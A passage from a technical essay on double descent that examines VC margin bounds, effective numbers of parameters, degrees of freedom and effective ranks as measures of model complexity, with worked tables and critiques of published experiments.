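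The second descent takes place at zero training error, so Lee and Cherkassky are right to use the relative bound there. Bounds based on local Rademacher complexity, which considers only functions close to the best one, also shrink like 1/n, while most others shrink like 1/√n, according to lecture slides from the University of Washington. According to the same slides, bounds rarely come out below 1 when computed with real values. The faster rate also doesn't make the parameter count a useful value for h, because both kinds of bound are vacuous once h is larger than n.

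### Why small weights limit the VC dimension

Lee and Cherkassky therefore need an h that can be small when the number of features is large, and they take it from Vapnik's work on margins. Consider a linear classifier on N features, which computes an output w·z + b for the feature vector z and predicts one class if the output is positive and the other if it is negative. Suppose all the feature vectors lie in a sphere of radius R. Suppose also that we count a labelling of a set of points only if every point has an output of at least 1 in the direction of its label. Then

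h ≤ min(R²‖w‖², N) + 1,

where ‖w‖² is the largest sum of squared weights we allow. Lee and Cherkassky take R = 1, so that h is at most min(‖w‖², N) + 1. A point with an output of 1 lies at a distance of 1/‖w‖ from the boundary between the classes, so small weights go with a wide margin.

The main step of the proof is short if we leave out the offset b and centre the sphere at the origin. Let A be the largest allowed length of w, and suppose the classifiers can produce every labelling of k points with this margin. Each label yᵢ is 1 or −1.

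1. For any labelling there is a w with yᵢ(w·zᵢ) ≥ 1 for every point. Adding up the k inequalities gives w·(y₁z₁ + … + yₖzₖ) ≥ k.
2. An inner product is at most the product of the two lengths, so the vector y₁z₁ + … + yₖzₖ has a length of at least k/A.
3. Now choose the labels by tossing coins. On average the cross terms cancel, and the expected squared length of that vector is the sum of the squared lengths of the points, which is at most kR². Some labelling therefore gives it a length of at most R√k.
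4. For that labelling k/A ≤ R√k, and so k ≤ R²A².

Four perpendicular inputs of length 1 show that the limit is tight. To give them outputs of 1 or −1 in any pattern, w needs a component of size 1 along each of them, so its squared length is 4. If the squared length can be at most 3.3, no w can produce every pattern, and by the proof no other set of four points in the unit sphere works either.

A limit on the norm does not reduce capacity without a margin condition. Halving all the weights does not move the boundary between the classes, so the linear rules with small weights include every linear rule, and their ordinary VC dimension is still N + 1. Because the bound relies on the margin, much as Bartlett's fat-shattering dimension does, its training error has to count any training point with an output below 1 as a mistake.

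A model that fits labels of 1 and −1 exactly meets the condition, because its output on every training example has the correct sign and a size of exactly 1. The support vector machine (SVM), the classifier that Vapnik and his co-workers built on this theory, chooses the w with the smallest norm for which every training output has the correct sign and a size of at least 1. This requirement is weaker than an exact fit, so on the same features the SVM's norm is never larger than that of the minimum-norm interpolator.

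### Two ways to lower the bound

The bound depends on the training error and the VC dimension h, and Lee and Cherkassky connect each descent with one of them. In the first descent, the number of features sets h, and the learner lowers the training error while h stays fixed. In the second descent, the training error is already zero, and the learner lowers h by finding an exact fit with smaller weights. Vapnik described both strategies in the 1990s, with neural networks as the example of fixing h and the SVM as the example of fixing the training error.

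The table applies the bound to 800 examples, with both constants set to 1, as Lee and Cherkassky do for clean data. The training errors in the first three rows are invented for illustration. The value of h in the last row comes from one of Lee and Cherkassky's experiments.

| Features | Training error | h | Bound on test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 6 | 33% |
| 20 | 5% | 21 | 21% |
| 50 | 2% | 51 | 28% |
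| 800 | 0 | 801 | 100% |
| Many more than 800 | 0 | 4.3 | 3.8% |

The first three rows form the classical U, and the last two form the second descent. Near the threshold the weights are very large, so the number of features determines h. With more features, smaller weights can fit the data exactly, and at some point their squared norm drops below N and determines h instead.

When complexity is measured by the norm of the weights, the penalty can fall as the network grows, which is impossible when complexity is measured by the number of hidden units. The theory does not imply that the second minimum is lower than the first. Whether it is lower depends on how small the weights can be in an exact fit, which in turn depends on the data.

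### The experiments

Most of the experiments use MNIST images of the digits 5 and 8, with 800 for training and 2,000 for testing. The models compute random ReLU or random Fourier features of each image and train only the output weights, by least squares or as an SVM. These models are the right place to start, because the margin theorem is about linear classifiers whose features do not depend on the training data.

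The interpolation threshold was near 800 features for least squares and near 100 for the SVM. Least squares has to output exactly 1 or −1 for each of the 800 images, which takes about one feature per image. The SVM only has to put each image on the right side of the decision boundary with some margin, and fives and eights differ enough that about 100 features are enough. The threshold therefore depends on the fitting method as well as on the number of parameters and examples.

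Lee and Cherkassky plotted the bound against the measured test error, using the number of features as h before the threshold and the squared norm after it. They report that the bound reproduces the double descent. In another test, they fixed the number of features at 500 or 1,500 and varied the number of training images. The bound again followed the measured error closely, including in the range where more data make the test error worse.

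They then corrupted 5% or 10% of the labels and, in separate runs, added random noise to the pixels. With 5% label noise and a₁ = a₂ = 1, the bound was below the measured error, by a larger margin in the second descent. With a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 1, it fitted well at every noise level they tried. They kept these values for a subset of CIFAR10, with 800 training and 2,000 test images of cats and cars, and report a good fit there too.

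The margin theorem may explain why label noise hurts large models. Suppose a mislabelled image lies at a distance of 0.2 from a correctly labelled one of the same class. An exact fit must output 1 for one image and −1 for the other, and a change of 2 over a distance of 0.2 needs a weight vector of length at least 10. The squared norm is then at least 100, and with 800 examples and both constants at 1 the bound is at least 39%. A small model can avoid this by not fitting the wrong label. Label noise favoured the small models in Lee and Cherkassky's runs. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* reports the same pattern for networks that learn from the outputs of a noisy teacher. After long training, smaller networks predict better than overparametrised ones when the labels are very noisy, and worse when there is little noise.

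Lee and Cherkassky also trained complete networks. They estimated h by the squared norm of the output layer, but only where the training error was below 1%. One trained network had a squared norm of 2.3 and a test error of 3.1%. For networks with one hidden layer, they used 200 training images and 6,000 epochs, or passes through the data. The estimated h decreased as they added hidden units, and the bound stayed close to the measured error. Longer training slightly lowered the training error and slightly raised the norm. Networks with two hidden layers gave similar results, as did LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, when they varied the width of its last hidden layer.

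All of these are two-class problems with at most a few hundred training images, apart from the runs that varied the sample size. Lee and Cherkassky leave regression and low-dimensional data to future work. VC bounds for regression have a different form, and nobody had yet applied them to the second descent.

### One bound worked through

In one experiment with 800 training images, the squared norm was 3.3 and the measured test error was 3.7%. With h = 3.3, the simplified formula gives about 8%, the product of 3h/n = 0.0124 and ln(n/h) + 1 = 6.49. The theorem adds 1 to the squared norm, which makes h = 4.3 and raises the bound to about 10%.

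This bound is less than three times the measured error, which is notable because most bounds for such models exceed 100%, but its value depends on the constants. The next table uses h = 4.3 and 800 examples throughout.

| a₁ and a₂ | Without the confidence term | With the confidence term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 3.3% | 3.8% |
| 3 and 1 | 10.0% | 11.3% |
| 4 and 2 | 14.9% | 16.5% |

Only the last row gives a bound guaranteed to hold for every distribution. Lee and Cherkassky chose the values in the other two rows because the resulting curves matched real data. They argue that the worst-case values must allow for the most awkward distributions, which makes the bounds too crude for real data sets. They also point out that the values 3 and 1 work at several noise levels and on two kinds of images.

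This is a reasonable defence of the formula as an empirical rule, but we have to judge such a rule by its predictions on data that had no part in setting the constants, and the only such test they describe is the CIFAR10 subset. In the run with 5% label noise, the version with both constants at 1 was below the true error, so it was not an upper bound. Still, the constants are not the most serious difficulty, because the proved values would give a bound of 16.5%, which is far from vacuous, if everything else in the calculation held.

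### The radius of the data

The step from R²‖w‖² to ‖w‖² is harder to defend. Lee and Cherkassky scale each feature to lie between −1 and 1 and then treat the feature vectors as lying in a sphere of radius 1. That is correct for a single feature, but a vector of 2,000 such features can be as long as √2000, or about 45.

With R² = 2,000 and a squared norm of 3.3, the product is 6,600. This exceeds the number of features, so the theorem gives h ≤ 2,001, which is more than twice the number of examples and makes the bound vacuous. Dividing every feature by 45 would bring the data into the unit sphere, but the weights would have to be 45 times larger to keep the same outputs, so the product would still be about 6,600.

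The true radius may be much smaller than 45, because many features take values well inside their range and the classifier's offset lets us centre the sphere wherever it fits the data best. But with constants of 3 and 1, the simplified formula gives less than 100% only if R is below about 4.9. That requires the features, which range from −1 to 1, to lie typically within 0.11 of their central values. For R = 1 they would have to lie within about 0.02.

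The distance between the classes also makes a radius of 1 unlikely. A squared norm of 3.3 with outputs of 1 and −1 means that every training image of a five is at least 1.1 away from every training image of an eight. If all the images lay in a sphere of radius 1, this gap would be more than half the data set's diameter, and handwritten fives and eights are probably not that distinct. The same gap would be unremarkable in a much larger sphere.

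The isotropic regression example has the same difficulty. Its features have variance 1, so an input has squared length about p. The squared norm of the minimum-norm interpolator approaches r²/g + s²/(g − 1), where the first term comes from the part of the signal it captures and the second from fitting the noise. In regression, a scale replaces the margin. At scale 1, the standard deviation of the noise in our example, the fat-shattering dimension is at most p and also at most the squared input length times the squared norm. The table gives these quantities for signal strength 4 and noise variance 1.

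| Parameters per example | Squared norm | Squared norm × squared input length, per example | Limit on the dimension, per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 13.6 | 15 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 5.33 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 5.11 | 5.11 |

The squared norm falls by a factor of almost 27 between the first row and the last. Its product with the squared input length falls mostly just past the threshold and never drops below five per example. The limit on the dimension rises with model size until the model has about 5.2 parameters per example, then falls slowly towards five per example. The limit exceeds the number of examples at every size, so a guarantee of this type is always vacuous.

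One could still defend the explanation by relying on the bound's shape instead of its value. The product in the third column still falls as the model grows, so it could rank models of different sizes past the threshold even though it guarantees nothing. A later section discusses the separate question of whether the norm ranks models correctly, for which *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence* (2025) derives exact curves of test error against norm.

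Even for ranking, a norm means little until one has fixed the features and their scale. A lecture from the University of British Columbia compares polynomials of degree 1,000 that all fit the same data exactly. The first has the smallest norm when we write polynomials as combinations of Legendre polynomials, a standard set of mutually orthogonal ones. Its norm in that form is about 2, and it predicts tolerably. The second has the smallest norm when we write polynomials in ordinary powers of x, and its predictions are awful. In powers of x, the first has a norm of about 2 trillion and the second only about 2 million, so the far worse predictor has the smaller norm.

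### A norm known only after training

The theorem also requires us to fix the class before seeing the data, for example as all classifiers with a squared norm of at most 4. The experiments as they stand do not meet this condition. Van Erven's slides state a guarantee for linear regression with weights whose absolute values sum to at most B, where B is part of the definition of the class. Lee and Cherkassky train the classifier first, measure its norm, and then apply the theorem as though they had chosen that value as the limit in advance.

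For a linear model with fixed features, the repair is simple and adds little to the bound. Before training, list the limits 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on for the squared norm, and give the k-th limit a share η/(k(k + 1)) of the allowed failure probability. The shares add up to η, so all the bounds hold at once with probability at least 1 − η, and after training we can use the smallest limit that covers the solution. For example, a squared norm of 3.3 falls under the limit of 4, the third in the list, and with the proved constants and R = 1 the bound rises from 16.5% to 19.8%. The list is a structure in the sense of SRM. If we also choose the sphere or the margin by looking at the training inputs, the structure depends on the data, a complication we leave to the later discussion of SRM.

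No such repair works when the features are also trained, as in Lee and Cherkassky's networks. For example, a two-class network could memorise random labels in its early layers and have two units in its last hidden layer. The first unit outputs 1 for every training image with the first label and 0 for the others, and the second does the reverse. The output weights can then be 1 and −1, with a squared norm of 2, and all the training images lie in the unit sphere at that layer. With 800 images and the worst-case constants, the formula gives a bound of 12.6%, but the true test error is 50% because the labels were random.

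The output norm of a ReLU network can also shrink without any change in the function the network computes. If we multiply a hidden unit's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the unit's contribution to the squared output norm falls by a factor of 100. The batch normalisation in Lee and Cherkassky's networks limits this rescaling, because it fixes the scale of each unit's input, but it does not prevent the early layers from memorising.

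Lee and Cherkassky propose the output norm as a hypothesis, not a theorem, and only for settings in which a single factor varies, such as the number of hidden units or of epochs. They cite the close fit in their plots as support. Within those settings, with true labels, the evidence favours their hypothesis. The hardest test of it would be to train the same networks on random labels and see whether the output norm grows enough to push the bound above 50%.

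### Which VC dimension?

Lee and Cherkassky also describe a VC dimension that depends on the settings of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method for networks, which takes each step on a small batch of examples. In their account, training for more epochs raises the VC dimension. The VC dimension is usually defined as a property of a hypothesis class, as in the tutorial *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024). The number of epochs does not change which functions are in the class, so it cannot change the VC dimension in this sense.

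The usual definition also makes the theory general. *Techniques for mitigating overfitting in machine learning*, a review, argues that VC bounds and double descent are compatible because the bounds cover any learning algorithm that selects from the class, and so describe the worst case. On this view, VC theory permits the second descent but does not predict it. Lee and Cherkassky want to predict it, so they need a quantity that reflects what the algorithm actually did.

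Even if we keep the standard definition and take the class to be all the functions that SGD can reach with given settings, its VC dimension is too large to help. The random-label experiments showed that this class is also rich enough to memorise.

A better reading is that h refers to the smallest subclass, in a structure ordered by norm, that contains the trained classifier. This fits Lee and Cherkassky's statement that the second descent does not depend on a particular training algorithm or parametrisation, and that SVMs show it as well. SGD then matters only because it tends to end at solutions with small weights. Cherkassky has also long treated the VC dimension as something to measure in a working method, and in 2000 he published a paper with Xuhui Shao and William Li on estimating it by experiment. Read this way, the explanation is a margin bound of the same family as Bartlett's from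 1998. For random features it becomes a valid theorem once R² is back in the formula and the list of norm limits is fixed in advance, but including R² may raise the bound to 100% or more.

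## The case for the effective number of parameters

The parameter count and the VC dimension describe what a class of functions could do. Statisticians have long had another measure, the effective number of parameters, which describes how one fitted method uses its training labels. A method counts as simple if it averages over many labels to make a prediction, and complex if it relies on a few. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, extended this measure to new inputs and argued that the second descent disappears for trees, boosting and linear regression when complexity is measured this way. They deliberately left out neural networks.

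### Predictions as weighted sums of labels

Many methods are smoothers, meaning that each prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels:

prediction at x = u₁(x)y₁ + u₂(x)y₂ + … + uₙ(x)yₙ.

The simplest example is the k-nearest-neighbours method, which predicts the average label of the k training examples closest to x. Each of those k examples has a label weight of 1/k, and all the others have a weight of 0.

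Linear regression is also a smoother. In the earlier model with two weights and the single training input (1, 1), the minimum-norm prediction at a new input is the training label times half the sum of the new input's coordinates. The label weight is 0 at (1, −1) and 2 at (3, 1), so label weights in linear regression can exceed 1. A regression tree predicts the average label of the training examples in the same leaf as x, and a forest averages the label weights of its trees. In boosting, each new tree fits the labels minus the current predictions. The current predictions are weighted sums of the labels, so they are still weighted sums after the new tree's output is added.

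The label weights determine how much label noise affects a prediction. If each label has independent noise of variance s² and the label weights do not depend on the labels, the variance of the prediction is s² times the sum of the squared label weights. This sum is the squared length of the vector (u₁(x), …, uₙ(x)). With one nearest neighbour the variance is s², and with ten it is s²/10.

### The classical count

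In ordinary regression with p features and more than p examples, the squared lengths of these vectors at the n training inputs add up to p. This is because the table of label weights projects the n labels onto the p-dimensional space of fits that the model can produce, and the squared entries of a projection add up to its dimension. The classical effective number of parameters is the same sum for any smoother. For k nearest neighbours, it is n/k.

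Other classical definitions add up the weight that each label has in its own prediction, or work from the expected training error. They all give p for ordinary regression, but stop being informative at the interpolation threshold. If a method fits every set of labels exactly, and its label weights do not depend on the labels, then its prediction at each training input must put weight 1 on that input's own label and 0 on the rest. These definitions therefore give n for every such method. In the isotropic example, the effective number of parameters rises to n at the threshold and stays there, however the excess risk changes.

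The classical count was designed for error on fresh labels at the training inputs. Early statisticians often studied this kind of prediction, as when a farmer sows the same plots again. An interpolating method repeats the old label at each training input, and the old and new labels have independent noise, so every interpolating method has an expected squared error of 2s², where s² is the noise variance. Curth and colleagues point out that this makes a second descent impossible in this setting, which may be one reason why statisticians rarely encountered it. In the isotropic example with noise variance 1, this error is 2 for every interpolating model, while the error on new inputs is 4 with two parameters per example and 4.71 with ten.

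### Counting on new inputs

The remedy of Curth and colleagues is to measure the label weights at new inputs. Their effective number of parameters is

n × (the average squared length of the label-weight vector over the new inputs).

At the training inputs, this measure equals the classical parameter count. Its definition is based on variance because the alternatives depend on how strongly each training label affects the prediction at its own input, and a new input has no training label.

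For k nearest neighbours the new measure is again n/k, since the squares of k label weights of 1/k add up to 1/k. With 10,000 training examples, one neighbour gives 10,000 effective parameters, ten neighbours give 1,000, and averaging over the whole training set gives 1. A forest with 500 effective parameters on the same data averages about as much as 20-nearest-neighbours, since 10,000/500 = 20.

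The effective number of parameters falls when we average models that rely on different examples. Suppose that, for each prediction, two trees each use the label of a single training example, and the two examples are different. Each tree's label weights have a squared length of 1. Their average has label weights of ½ and ½, with a squared length of ½, so the effective number of parameters drops from n to n/2 even though the number of leaves has doubled.

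### Trees and boosting on two axes

Curth and colleagues criticize Belkin and colleagues' tree experiment for switching from leaves to trees on the horizontal axis. They repeated the experiment and varied the two quantities separately. With the number of trees fixed, test error fell as the number of leaves grew, then either rose again or leveled off. With the number of leaves fixed, it fell and leveled off as the number of trees grew. The double descent curve appears when we first add leaves to a single tree and then add more trees.

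"A U-turn on Double Descent" found that the peak in test error shifted or vanished when more trees were added while the single tree was still small. Test error could also fall a second time in models that never reached zero training error.

Boosting gave the same result. Belkin and colleagues had used trees with ten leaves and large corrections, added rounds until the training error was close to zero, and then averaged several independently boosted models. When Curth and colleagues varied the number of rounds and the number of averaged models separately, neither change produced a second descent in test error.

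Others had made this objection about forests before. According to *To Bag is to Prune* (2020), adding trees increases regularisation without changing the model's flexibility, so the axis is wrong. Buschjäger and Morik (2021), in *There is no Double-Descent in Random Forests*, suggested measuring a forest by the average number of nodes in its trees instead of the total. They relied on a theorem that gives a bound for a weighted average of classifiers. The Rademacher complexity term in that bound is the weighted average of the classifiers' individual complexities, so adding trees does not raise it. On five datasets with 15,000 to 45,000 examples, they trained forests of 256 trees and varied the maximum number of leaves per tree from 2 to 16,384. The forests' test error descended once on four datasets and rose slightly at the end on the fifth. Single trees overfitted in the classical way on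 four of the five.

*Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* repeated the forest experiment on MNIST in 2026, and test loss again peaked near the point of exact fit and dropped once trees were added. Nobody disputes the forest measurements, but researchers disagree about whether a forest of twenty trees is a more complex model than one tree.

Average size also cannot explain why forests beat single trees. Buschjäger and Morik estimated the Rademacher complexity from the number of nodes and features, and the forests had the higher complexity on four of the five datasets while predicting better. They also trained a forest to copy an overfitted tree, by labelling ten slightly perturbed copies of the training data with the tree's predictions, and the forest did not overfit. A single tree trained to copy a good forest did overfit, although its estimated complexity was lower.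 The effective number of parameters does better here because it falls as trees are added, as the error does.

### What the minimum-norm solution fits

In linear regression, the method does not visibly change at the interpolation threshold, but Curth and colleagues argue that, because of the minimum-norm solution, adding parameters past that point increases a different kind of complexity.

Let Φ be the matrix with a row for each of the n training examples and a column for each of the P features, where P is larger than n.

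1. The minimum-norm solution lies in the n-dimensional space that the rows of Φ span, as in the isotropic example.
2. The singular value decomposition of Φ supplies n perpendicular directions of length 1, the right singular vectors, which span that space. We can write the weights as a combination of these directions with n coefficients.
3. Fitting the labels exactly is now a problem with n equations and n unknowns, and it has one solution.
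4. To predict at a new input, we compute its coordinates along the n directions and multiply them by the n coefficients.

So the minimum-norm solution makes the same predictions as ordinary least squares on n derived features. In the small example, the row (1, 1) gives the direction (1, 1)/√2. The training input's coordinate along this direction is √2, so fitting the label 2 requires a coefficient of √2. Multiplying the direction by this coefficient gives the weights (1, 1), as before.

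The directions depend only on the inputs, so a method can find them without labels. If the features are centred, the directions are the principal components, along which the training inputs vary most. On this reading, adding features increases the number of fitted coefficients until it reaches n at the threshold. Adding more features then changes the directions these coefficients act on, but not their number.

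To separate the two effects, Curth and colleagues used principal component regression, which fits only the top k components. Test error followed a U-shaped curve as k grew with the number of excess features fixed, and an L-shaped curve as excess features were added with k fixed. Switching from increasing k to adding excess features before k reached n moved or removed the peak, and switching back and forth several times produced several peaks, including some past P = n. They also found that excess features help because the smallest singular values rose steeply as P grew, so the fit amplified noise less, as in the isotropic example.

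The argument is weaker for regression than for trees. In the tree experiment, a researcher decides when to stop adding leaves. In regression, Belkin and colleagues applied one rule at every size, and the change at P = n occurs because n examples can determine at most n coefficients. Curth and colleagues show that related methods peak elsewhere, but for the minimum-norm method the interpolation threshold still determines where the peak occurs.

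Excess features do not always help, either. In the isotropic example, the error curve along this second axis is U-shaped, with its lowest point at two parameters per example.

### The folded curves

Curth and colleagues computed the effective number of parameters for all three methods on the task of telling zeros from other digits. For each method, it rose along the first path and did not increase after the switch to the second. In regression, the classical count at the training inputs stayed at n past the threshold, while the count at new inputs fell.

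They then plotted test error against the effective number of parameters at new inputs. The models from the second descent now fell in the same range as smaller models, and the double descent shape was gone. For each number of trees, or of excess features, they also traced how test error changed as they shrank the model along the first axis, and found U-shaped curves. The curves for larger ensembles were lower and further left, and rose more gently near an exact fit.

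The measure thus turns one double descent curve into a family of U-shaped curves, and the isotropic example shows how far apart these curves can be.

### The measure in the isotropic example

The label weights in linear regression do not depend on the labels, so the effective number of parameters at new inputs is exactly n times the variance divided by s². The variance formulas from the first section then give

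- ng/(1 − g) below the threshold, and
- n/(g − 1) above it,

where g is the number of parameters per example. A model with g parameters per example and a model with 1/g have the same effective number. The table pairs them up for signal strength 4 and noise variance 1.

| Effective parameters per example | Below the threshold: g | Excess risk | Above the threshold: g | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
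| 0.11 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 10 | 3.71 |
| 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 4 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 10 | 1.1 | 10.4 |

Let m be the effective number of parameters per example. Below the threshold, the excess risk is m because there is no bias. Above the threshold, it is m + 4/(1 + m), which is U-shaped with a minimum of 3 at m = 1. The interpolating models therefore form a classical curve when plotted by themselves, with bias falling and variance rising as m grows.

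The gap between the two curves is the bias, 4/(1 + m). It is small near the peak, where the two models in the last row are almost equally bad, and large for smooth models. Regressions with one parameter for every ten examples and with ten parameters per example have the same effective number, but the excess risk of the second is more than thirty times as large. The ordering sought in the first section puts the models with ten, four and two parameters per example ahead of the small ones. The effective number comes close to that ordering, but it gives the same value to models with very different errors.

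### Does the measure explain the second descent or restate it?

The second descent in this example is a fall in variance. If we define complexity as variance, complexity falls too, but we learn little about why the error falls. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, by Oskar Allerbo and Thomas Schön, makes a similar criticism. They prove that if the labels are pure noise with variance v, the expected test error of a linear smoother is v(1 + m). The effective number of parameters is then a rescaled test error on pure noise. They conclude that, "by construction", there is never a double descent for such measures.

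With two parameters per example, m is 1, and the formula gives a test error of 10, the same as we found earlier for the isotropic example with random labels. With the true labels the error was 4, although the effective number of parameters is n in both cases.

That comparison also shows that Allerbo and Schön overstate their objection. The measure equals test error only when there is no signal. With a signal, test error also includes bias, which the measure leaves out, and the table has pairs of models with equal values of the measure but very different errors. A double descent caused by bias would still appear when error is plotted against this measure. The objection is right about the peak in the isotropic example, where variance accounts for 10 of the 10.4 in the last row.

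A defender can answer that plotting error against variance is no more circular than the textbook U-shaped curve, whose horizontal axis always measured variance. In ordinary regression the average variance at the training inputs is s²p/n, so the parameter count p is n times that variance divided by s². The same formula gives the classical count n/k for k nearest neighbours, where the variance is s²/k. Curth and colleagues note that explicit discussion of the bias-variance trade-off goes back at least to Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani's 1990 book on additive models, which discussed it for smoothers.

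The defence succeeds as an account of the history. It also makes clear that the only substantive claim in the U-shaped curve was that models with more variance have less bias. This holds within each family: among interpolating models in the isotropic example, bias falls steadily as m rises. It fails across families, because a small regression has no bias in this example at any level of variance, while an interpolating one has a good deal, so the example has two trade-offs where the classical picture needs one.

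The effective number of parameters has some predictive value. For linear smoothers, we can calculate it from the training inputs and new inputs, without test labels. Curth and colleagues tried using it to choose between models with zero training error, which can't be compared by training error. They boosted trees with six limits on the number of leaves and seven learning rates, and kept the combinations that brought the training error below 0.0001 within 500 rounds. Among these, models with a lower effective number of parameters tended to have a lower test error.

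This is the best evidence that the measure is useful, but Curth and colleagues call it anecdotal, and the rule can fail. In the isotropic example it would select ten parameters per example over two, giving an excess risk of 3.71 instead of 3. It should work when the candidates differ mainly in variance. For trees and boosting, the link between squared label weights and variance is only approximate, because the labels help decide where a tree splits. Curth and colleagues acknowledge this and instead interpret the measure as an effective number of neighbours, which still holds for trees and forests.

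### Degrees of freedom matched to ordinary regression

In *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) measure a method's complexity by its degrees of freedom. This is the number of features an ordinary regression would need to have the same gap between test error and training error, which statisticians call optimism.

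For an ordinary regression on d Gaussian features, the expected test error is s²(1 + d/(n − d − 1)) and the expected training error is s²(1 − d/n). The optimism is therefore

s²(d/n + d/(n − d − 1)).

This grows from 0 to infinity as d goes from 0 to n − 1, so every positive gap corresponds to exactly one d, which need not be a whole number. If x is a method's optimism divided by s², then for large n

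d/n = 1 + x/2 − √(1 + x²/4).

The definition applies to any prediction method, and its value never exceeds n − 1. Patil and colleagues define two versions. The emergent degrees of freedom use the real labels, so bias counts towards complexity. For the intrinsic degrees of freedom, the same method is trained on pure noise, so only its capacity to overfit counts. For linear smoothers, the intrinsic version is closely related to a measure that Bo Luan and co-workers proposed in 2021, and it rises and falls with the measure of Curth and colleagues when the models interpolate.

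Applied to the isotropic example, the formulas give these values.

| Parameters per example | Excess risk | Intrinsic degrees of freedom per example | Emergent degrees of freedom per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1.1 | 10.4 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 3.33 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 3.71 | 0.41 | 0.80 |

Below the threshold both versions equal the parameter count, which is an advantage over the effective number at new inputs. In order of intrinsic degrees of freedom, the six models have excess risks of 3.71, 3.33, 1, 3, 9 and 10.4, which form a U. But the U depends on which models we include. A regression with one parameter for every four examples has 0.25 degrees of freedom per example and an excess risk of 0.33, so adding it at the left of the list makes the curve rise, fall and rise again. Every interpolating method has at least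 about 0.38 intrinsic degrees of freedom per example, because it fits the training noise and its optimism is at least s².

The circularity is clearest in the emergent version. An interpolating method has zero training error, so its optimism equals its test error. Its emergent degrees of freedom are therefore an increasing function of test error, and this function is the same for all interpolating methods. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that they start from an estimate of prediction error, for instance from cross-validation, and work back to the degrees of freedom. This gives a useful common scale for reporting how much a method overfits, but it cannot explain why one interpolating model predicts better than another.

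Among methods that don't interpolate, the scale provides information that test error alone does not. Patil and colleagues simulated a linear model with 200 examples and 100 features and tuned several methods on it. Ridge regression predicted best but had many more emergent degrees of freedom than tuned nearest neighbours, so lower complexity did not mean lower error across methods. They also repeated the forest experiment with 2,000 simulated examples and 50 features. Both versions of the measure fell as they added trees past the point of exact fit, and both stayed well below n.

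### Measuring the features instead of the fit

Allerbo and Schön want a measure that owes nothing to prediction error. They start from a model's feature vectors φ(x), the quantities that it multiplies by weights and adds up. If two inputs have parallel feature vectors, the prediction at one fixes the prediction at the other, and the model is constrained. If the vectors are perpendicular, the model can set the two predictions independently. Their feature-similarity complexity is

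1 − E[ (φ(x)·φ(x′))² / (‖φ(x)‖² ‖φ(x′)‖²) ],

where x and x′ are independent random inputs and E is the average over them. The fraction is the squared cosine of the angle between the two feature vectors, so the measure runs from 0, when all feature vectors are parallel, to 1, when they are all perpendicular.

Allerbo and Schön show that their measure, which they call model complexity, increases with the degree of a polynomial kernel and with the number of splits in a decision tree, and that for k nearest neighbours it is 1 − (k − 1)/(n − 1). For a forest it increases with the number of trees, more so when the trees differ from one another, whereas the effective number of parameters decreases as trees are added. The two disagree because model complexity measures what a model could express, while the effective number describes the particular function that training produced.

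In the isotropic example with Gaussian features, the average squared cosine between two independent inputs is 1/p, so the measure is 1 − 1/p. With 100 examples, it is 0.98 at p = 50, 0.99 at the peak (p = 100) and 0.999 at p = 1,000. The measure increases with p, so plotting error against it still gives a double descent curve. It does not depend on the number of examples, n, so it cannot locate the peak, which moves with n. It also leaves out any penalty on the weights. Ridge regression uses the same features as the minimum-norm method, so the two have the same complexity at the threshold, where the excess risk is about 1.6 for ridge regression and infinite for the minimum-norm method.

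Allerbo and Schön reran Belkin and colleagues' experiments with this measure, using 1,000 training images for random features and networks and 10,000 for forests. For random Fourier features and forests, complexity by this measure grew along the original axes, and the second descent remained. Allerbo and Schön take this as evidence that double descent is real for models with fixed features.

In neural networks and boosting, the features change during training, so Allerbo and Schön take the feature vector to be the gradient of the output with respect to the model's parameters, which measures how the output would respond to a small change in each one. They average the complexity over training, giving more weight to the steps that lower the loss more. On MNIST, the large networks, which started from random weights, were less complex than some smaller ones that had inherited trained weights,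 and the second descent vanished when test error was plotted against complexity. They then trained networks of every width from random weights on images of cats and dogs from CIFAR10. Test error showed a double descent when plotted against the number of hidden units but not against feature-similarity complexity, because complexity eventually fell as the networks grew. Boosted trees of increasing depth behaved the same way.

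These results suggest that wide networks can fit their data while using simpler features than narrower ones. The evidence is limited to networks with one hidden layer and images of 8 by 8 pixels, and Allerbo and Schön computed the networks' complexity from only 20 training images at a time. The averaging rule also matters because it gives little weight to the last steps of training, when the loss has little left to fall. Yet in linear regression, the last 1% of the training loss makes the difference between a finite error and an infinite one. A rule that gives the final steps more weight might bring the peak back.

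## The case for the effective rank of the data

To compute the effective number of parameters, we need the label weights of a particular fitted model. For minimum-norm linear regression, we can estimate the variance without fitting a model, from how much the inputs vary in each direction. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) uses this estimate to derive a condition for benign overfitting, in which a linear model fits noisy labels exactly but its excess risk over the best linear rule still goes to zero as the amount of data grows. The condition depends on two effective ranks of the input data and doesn't include the parameter count or the VC dimension.

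### Two effective ranks

The covariance matrix of the inputs records how the features vary together. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions along which the inputs are uncorrelated, and the eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance along the i-th direction. Sort the eigenvalues from largest to smallest, leave out the first k, and call the rest the tail. The two effective ranks of the tail are

- rₖ = (sum of the tail eigenvalues) / (largest tail eigenvalue), and
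- Rₖ = (sum of the tail eigenvalues)² / (sum of their squares).

If the tail consists of m equal eigenvalues, both ranks are m. If the eigenvalues are unequal, both ranks are less than m. For example, a tail with one eigenvalue of 1 and a hundred of 0.01 has 101 directions, but rₖ is 2 and Rₖ is about 4. In general, Rₖ lies between rₖ and rₖ². Statisticians usually use "effective rank" to mean r₀, as *Benign overfitting without concentration* (2021) points out.

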